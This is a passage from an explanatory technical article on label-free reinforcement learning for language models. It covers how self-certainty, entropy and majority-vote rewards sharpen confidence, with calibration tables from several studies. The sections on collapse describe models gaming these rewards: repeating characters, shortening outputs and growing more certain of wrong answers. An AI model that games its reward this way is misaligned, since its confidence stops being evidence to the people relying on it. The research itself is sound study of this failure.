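With $\beta = 0.5$, the power is 3. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two answers, the cubes are 0.343 and 0.027, and dividing by their sum gives 0.93 and 0.07. The model now gives the right answer on 93% of runs instead of 70% if the first answer is right, and on 7% instead of 30% if the second is.

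The sharpening is even stronger if the reward follows the current model $\pi$, as in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. The objective is then

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi(y)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)],$$

and for any $\beta$ below 1, the maximum puts all the probability on the answer that was likelier at the start. Agarwal and colleagues used a weight of 0.001.

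He and colleagues analyze majority voting, in which an attempt earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$. At that value, a probability of 0.7 rises to 0.945 after one round and 0.992 after two. They prove that the probability converges to 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes that answer more likely.

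To test this, they trained the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500, using an entropy reward. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more certain of its most probable response without changing whether that response was right. The most probable response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### When training collapses

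The same researchers also trained the model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting as the reward. At first, accuracy on three competition sets matched or exceeded that of training with correct answers. Later, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty weight and number of attempts changed when this happened, but nearly every setting eventually failed. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

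The worked example has only two possible outputs, so it leaves out another problem, which is that a model writing long outputs can become more certain without settling on an answer. He and colleagues found different failures for different rewards:

- Self-certainty and majority voting degraded gradually.
- The probability of the whole output favoured very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product.
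- Entropy rewards averaged over the output led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues gave their 1.5-billion-parameter model an entropy reward, and after a few updates it repeated the same character whatever the prompt.

The starting model also affects how long training lasts before it collapses. With majority voting, the rewards for pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost stopped matching correctness by step 200. For a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the match stayed above 80% throughout. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before collapsing tended to gain more from ordinary training with correct answers.

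In runs of 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B remained stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. think that a small training set causes local overfitting and leaves the model's general behaviour mostly intact. Training on the 40 problems of a test set, without their answers, was also stable. They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small set of target questions.

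But a model can stay accurate on other problems while growing more certain of wrong answers to its training problems. In one test, the researchers trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32 and agreement among the model's answers was still increasing, yet accuracy on two separate competition sets had improved.

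It is less clear why training on wrong answers helped elsewhere. To find an explanation, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards share a component across whole batches of questions. Errors without a shared component would tend to cancel out. According to the paper, it is unsettled when label-free training works.

### Why a rewarded signal can stop being evidence

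If a model gives its leading answer on 70% of runs for each question in a group, and that answer is right for 70% of the questions and the alternative is right for the rest, then agreement between runs is perfectly calibrated. If training cubes the probabilities, the leading answer appears on 93% of runs but is still right for only 70% of the questions, so agreement is overconfident by 23 points. The accuracy of a single run nevertheless rises from 58% to about 67%, so the training looks successful if only accuracy is measured.

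This kind of damage can be reversible. Cubing turns leading probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.985 and 0.999 but keeps their order, so AUROC need not change. A correction fitted on questions with known answers could restore the scale, much as a higher temperature largely corrected Kadavath and colleagues' models after preference training. But in practice, eight runs would usually all agree at either probability, so their agreement would not distinguish the two questions.

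The problem is more serious when a model raises its certainty in ways unrelated to the answer, such as repeating itself or adding a solved problem to its response. Its certainty may then no longer rank right answers above wrong ones, and rescaling the scores cannot correct the ranking.

Training that rewards only correctness can also raise confidence, but it lowers the probability of a wrong answer whenever another attempt at the question succeeds. Rewarding certainty does not correct wrong answers in this way, and neither does drawing more samples, since the samples can agree on a wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that measuring how often this happens requires labelled questions.

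### Calibration before and after training

Few studies have measured calibration before and after this kind of training. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct results. It tested models trained in an earlier study on about 14,000 mathematics problems without answers, and used the average probability of the tokens in a response as the measure of confidence. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AMC and three AIME competitions, calculated from the results for each set.

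| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | 23.5% | 0.926 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Self-certainty | 24.1% | 0.951 | 0.711 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Entropy | 32.4% | 0.979 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority voting | 27.1% | 0.933 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | None | 27.3% | 0.911 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Self-certainty | 38.5% | 0.955 | 0.570 |
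| Qwen3-8B-Base | Entropy | 34.8% | 0.960 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Majority voting | 32.2% | 0.946 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 13.4% | 0.843 | 0.710 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Self-certainty | 15.9% | 0.879 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Entropy | 10.6% | 0.876 | 0.770 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Majority voting | 15.3% | 0.864 | 0.711 |

Average confidence rose in all nine comparisons, as the sharpening account predicts. ECE still fell in five of the six Qwen comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. ECE rose where accuracy fell. On AIME 2025, for example, majority voting lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 13.3% to 7.5% while its confidence rose from 0.912 to 0.937.

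The high ECE values reflect the signal more than the training, since they were nearly as high or higher before training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that, without calibration, neither the probability of a text nor its token entropy is a probability of being correct.

These results do not include AUROC, so they cannot show whether certainty became worse at identifying errors. For Intuitor, Zhao, Kang and colleagues compared the self-certainty of right and wrong answers on MATH-500, using a rank test closely related to AUROC. The Intuitor model was more certain overall than the starting model, but its self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better than the starting model's or the GRPO model's did. This suggests that a signal can remain informative when it is rewarded, at least in a model that has not collapsed.

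Zhang and colleagues also tested a different kind of label-free training, which used RLCR's reward but treated the majority answer as correct. The trained model's stated confidence had a lower AUROC than the original model's in six of eight comparisons, across two Qwen3 models and four question sets. On AIME 2024, AUROC fell from 0.652 to 0.574 for the 4-billion-parameter model but rose from 0.642 to 0.744 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

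Their own method, test-time calibration learning (TTCL), instead trains the model to state, as its confidence, the share of its attempts that gave the same answer. If this share is calculated from the current model's attempts, training can raise both agreement and stated confidence on a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found this on four AIME 2024 problems, where stated confidence rose towards 1 as the model's attempts converged on a wrong answer.

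To prevent this, TTCL stores the share measured before training and moves it only 1% of the way towards the current model's share after each pass through the questions. The targets therefore mostly reflect the original model's agreement. With this change, ECE on AIME 2024 fell from 0.739 to 0.065 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and AUROC rose from 0.652 to 0.856. But if the original model usually gave the same wrong answer to a question, TTCL would still train it to state high confidence in that answer.
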